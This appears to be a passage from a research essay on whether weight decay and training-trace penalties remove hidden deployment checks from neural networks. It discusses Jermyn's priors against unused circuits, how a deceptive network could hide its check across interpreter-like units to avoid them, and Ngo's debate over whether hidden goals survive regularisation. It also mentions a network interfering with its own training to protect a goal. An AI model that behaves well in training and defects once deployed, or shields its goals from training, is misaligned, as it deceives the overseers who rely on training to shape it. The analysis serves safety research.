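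Two more general results describe how weight decay changes a network that already fits its data. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that training with small weight decay has a fast phase, in which the network fits the data, and a slow phase, in which it drifts towards a smaller norm while still fitting. The drift takes time of order 1/λ, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. At the settings above, that is about 100,000 steps, which agrees with the half-life of an unused weight. Musat proves that near a perfect fit, the gradient of the training loss is perpendicular to the set of weights that fit. The training loss therefore keeps the network on that set but doesn't resist movement along it, and weight decay moves the network along the set in the direction that reduces the norm fastest.

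These theorems need conditions that large language models probably don't meet. Both apply in the limit of very small weight decay and very small training steps. Musat assumes that the network fits every example exactly. Boursier and colleagues exclude cases where the weights would grow indefinitely without decay, as they do when a network learns to classify perfectly separable examples. A language model never predicts its training text perfectly and may see most of it only once. Under those conditions, weight decay may mainly change the effective learning rate and do little to select simpler solutions. The half-life of an unused weight is more certain because it follows from the update rule, provided that the training examples don't affect the weight.

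### When the gate shares its weights

Someone who thinks a clause adds almost nothing to the description length can reply that it reuses parts of the network that are also used for other things. Training examples that depend on those parts keep weight decay from removing them. Only the connection the clause adds is left unprotected, and even that may share its weights with other computations.

This reply is right about the parts, but sharing a weight doesn't fully protect the connection. In Musat's case, both weights contribute to the output on the only training example. That example requires their sum to stay at 2 but doesn't constrain their difference, which weight decay reduces from 2 to 0. With plain gradient descent, the difference shrinks at the same rate as an unused weight would. A clause that training stored in such a difference would disappear even though every weight involved contributed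 to the output.

A shared clause is safe from weight decay only if no available change to the weights would remove it while preserving the outputs on the training data and reducing the norm. The dependence on the "in training" feature meets this condition because removing it would increase the norm. An arbitrary connection from F to B is less likely to meet it. If the machinery for B is also used for a thousand other requests, removing the connection might require small adjustments to thousands of weights, but weight decay can make many small adjustments at once. The connection is better protected if it is a by-product of something that some training examples reward, such as a general tendency to treat real customers differently from examiners.

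### Penalising circuits that training never exercises

Weight decay penalises unused machinery only incidentally. Adam Jermyn's *Training Trace Priors* (2022) proposed penalising it deliberately. The proposal starts from the idea that deceptive networks need machinery that determines when and how they defect, and that this machinery is never active in training. Developers could therefore record what each part of a network does on the training data and penalise networks with parts that are never used.

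Jermyn works this out for a circuit of gates that each output 0 or 1 (these are logic gates, so a clause's gate in the earlier sense might consist of several). Let p_i(j) be the share of training examples on which gate i outputs j. His prior gives each circuit a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ_i Σ_j p_i(j) ln p_i(j)).

The sum over j, with its minus sign, is the entropy of a gate's output. It is zero for a constant gate, which always gives the same output, and ln 2 for a balanced gate, which gives each output half the time. Since exp(ln 2) = 2, a circuit's weight falls by a factor of two, or one bit, for each gate that is constant instead of balanced. The prior also needs a complexity penalty, because otherwise a circuit could gain weight by adding balanced gates that serve no purpose.

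A simple deployment check is a gate that always outputs 0 in training and 1 in deployment, so it loses the full bit. But many useful gates are unbalanced too. If cats are much more common than dogs in the training images, a circuit for recognising dogs will rarely be active, and the prior will penalise it. Jermyn therefore prefers a version that replaces the entropy with −Σ_j p_i(j)^m for a large m. With m = 20, a gate that outputs 1 on a tenth of the examples loses only about 0.2 bits, while a constant gate loses about 1.4. The aim is for each gate to have given each output at least a few times.

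In *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors*, Jermyn adds that any output that never varies in training should become a constant input. For the deployment check, that means replacing the test with a fixed 0, after which the rest of the branch does nothing and a complexity penalty can remove it. A penalty on circuit depth has a similar effect, since recomputing a constant on each input takes extra steps. But this replacement is much easier to make in a circuit than in a network that changes by small steps. A commenter on the original proposal made this point about a network trained only on pictures of dogs. A constant would always give the right answer, but gradient descent can't replace millions of random weights with one constant in a single step. The commenter thought a network might learn to satisfy the penalty early on, in some contorted way, before it was capable of deception. Honest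 and deceptive networks would then receive the same penalty, so the penalty would no longer favour the honest ones.

Jermyn's own main objection is that the deployment check can happen in different parts of the circuit for different inputs. Each part then also does other things, so no gate looks suspicious. He thinks this takes only a few extra bits. The commenter describes a crude version, a network with two mirror-image halves that chooses between them at random. Whenever a neuron in one half fires, its counterpart in the other doesn't, so every neuron fires half the time whatever the network computes. Jermyn is not very worried by this version, because doubling the circuit adds enough complexity for an ordinary complexity penalty to rule it out. He is more worried about arrangements that need only a few extra gates, and concludes that his priors make deception only a few bits less likely.

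Another commenter suggested using weight decay instead, to shrink weights the network doesn't use. Jermyn replied that a network could avoid this penalty too if every weight had some use. The commenter objected that a network with a moving check also needs weights to decide where the check happens, and that decay would act on those as well. It was also unclear why training would build several copies of the check and choose among them.

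Jermyn answered with the example of an interpreter, a program that reads the lines of another program and carries them out. A network might learn to act as one because working with higher-level instructions is useful. Its layers would consist of repeated units, each carrying out one line in a language the network developed during training. If the language has loops, the number of lines before the deployment check depends on the input. Suppose the check comes straight after a three-line loop. Unit 16 carries out the check when the loop runs five times, and unit 25 does when it runs eight times. Both units carry out other instructions on other inputs, so all of their gates vary and all of their weights have a use, without any part of the network having to plan to hide the check.

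The example answers the commenter's question about where the copies come from, because the units exist for other reasons. But reusing those units protects the test from decay better than it protects the rest of the branch. The network still has to store the line "if deployed, do B", along with any instructions for B that it doesn't use elsewhere. Decay would shrink the weights that store those instructions, but not the weights that carry them out. If B were short and made from existing routines, decay would have very little to act on. Jermyn offers the interpreter only as a possibility and gives no evidence that trained networks contain one.

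### Whether a small penalty adds up

The AI researcher Richard Ngo expects regularisation, the general term for penalties such as weight decay, to gradually replace a deceptive network's hidden goal with a simpler one, since many hidden goals would produce equally good behaviour in training. If "make staples" took less to represent than "make paperclips", the network's goal would drift from paperclips to staples. He thinks it would be simpler still to drop the hidden goal and pursue the reward directly, so a network that had to pretend to pursue the reward for long enough could end up actually pursuing it.

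Several people disagreed in the discussion that followed. One pointed out that the network would need a pointer to the reward, which could take more description than a very simple hidden goal. Another made Hubinger's point that a deceptive network can derive the need for high reward from its goal instead of storing it. A further reply was that goals built from existing concepts need so little extra description that they would be stable, and that regularisation doesn't seem to stop pretrained models from representing all kinds of high-level facts. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay in pretraining makes a model's representations easier to separate with a linear readout, and that such models gain more from fine-tuning. If anything, then, weight decay might make features easier to point to.

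Ngo replied with the example of a network that begins each of a million episodes by reasoning from its hidden goal to the conclusion that it should behave well, and then behaves perfectly. He argued that even a small penalty on description length adds up over so many updates. He also expected a penalty on the time the extra reasoning takes. That penalty hardly applies to a gate that adds a single step.

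The 2^-L prior instead applies a clause's penalty once, so a 10-bit clause lowers a rule's probability by the same factor whether training lasts for one update or a million. As *Weight Decay Induces Low-Rank Attention Layers* (2024) explains, the usual justification of weight decay treats the squared norm as a prior over weights. That prior also enters the calculation once, however many steps it takes to find the best weights.

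Ngo's claim concerns the route to that solution, and a calculation shows how the two views can be consistent. Suppose each update has a 1 in 100,000 chance of removing a clause and a 1 in 100 million chance of creating one. A network that starts with the clause has about a 37 per cent chance of still having it after 100,000 updates. After a million updates, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, and it stays there because removals and creations then balance. The penalty grows during training but levels off at 10 bits, the same penalty a prior would have applied at the start. It could exceed 10 bits only if training kept removing clauses and almost never created new ones.

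Weight decay can remove a clause only if the network can lose it through small changes that don't make it worse at the training task. The norm of the weights must also fall along the way, because weight decay penalizes large weights, not long descriptions. This is a problem for Ngo's example, because a pointer to staples may need weights as large as a pointer to paperclips does, even if its address is much shorter. Training on the examples must also not restore what decay removes, and training must continue for long enough. The reversion of the narrow medical models doesn't show that decay alone would be enough, because the general solution also fitted their data better.

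A stored clause with its own weights meets these conditions better than the hidden goals Ngo discusses. Its outgoing weights can shrink to zero without changing any training output. A deceptive network's hidden goal, by contrast, is the reason it does A in training, so weakening the goal could damage A unless another motive took over at the same rate. Ngo allows that a modular network might keep its goal, or that a network might interfere with its own training to protect it. A silent clause could last just as long if it formed near the end of training, or if it consisted almost entirely of weights the assistant needs for other tasks.
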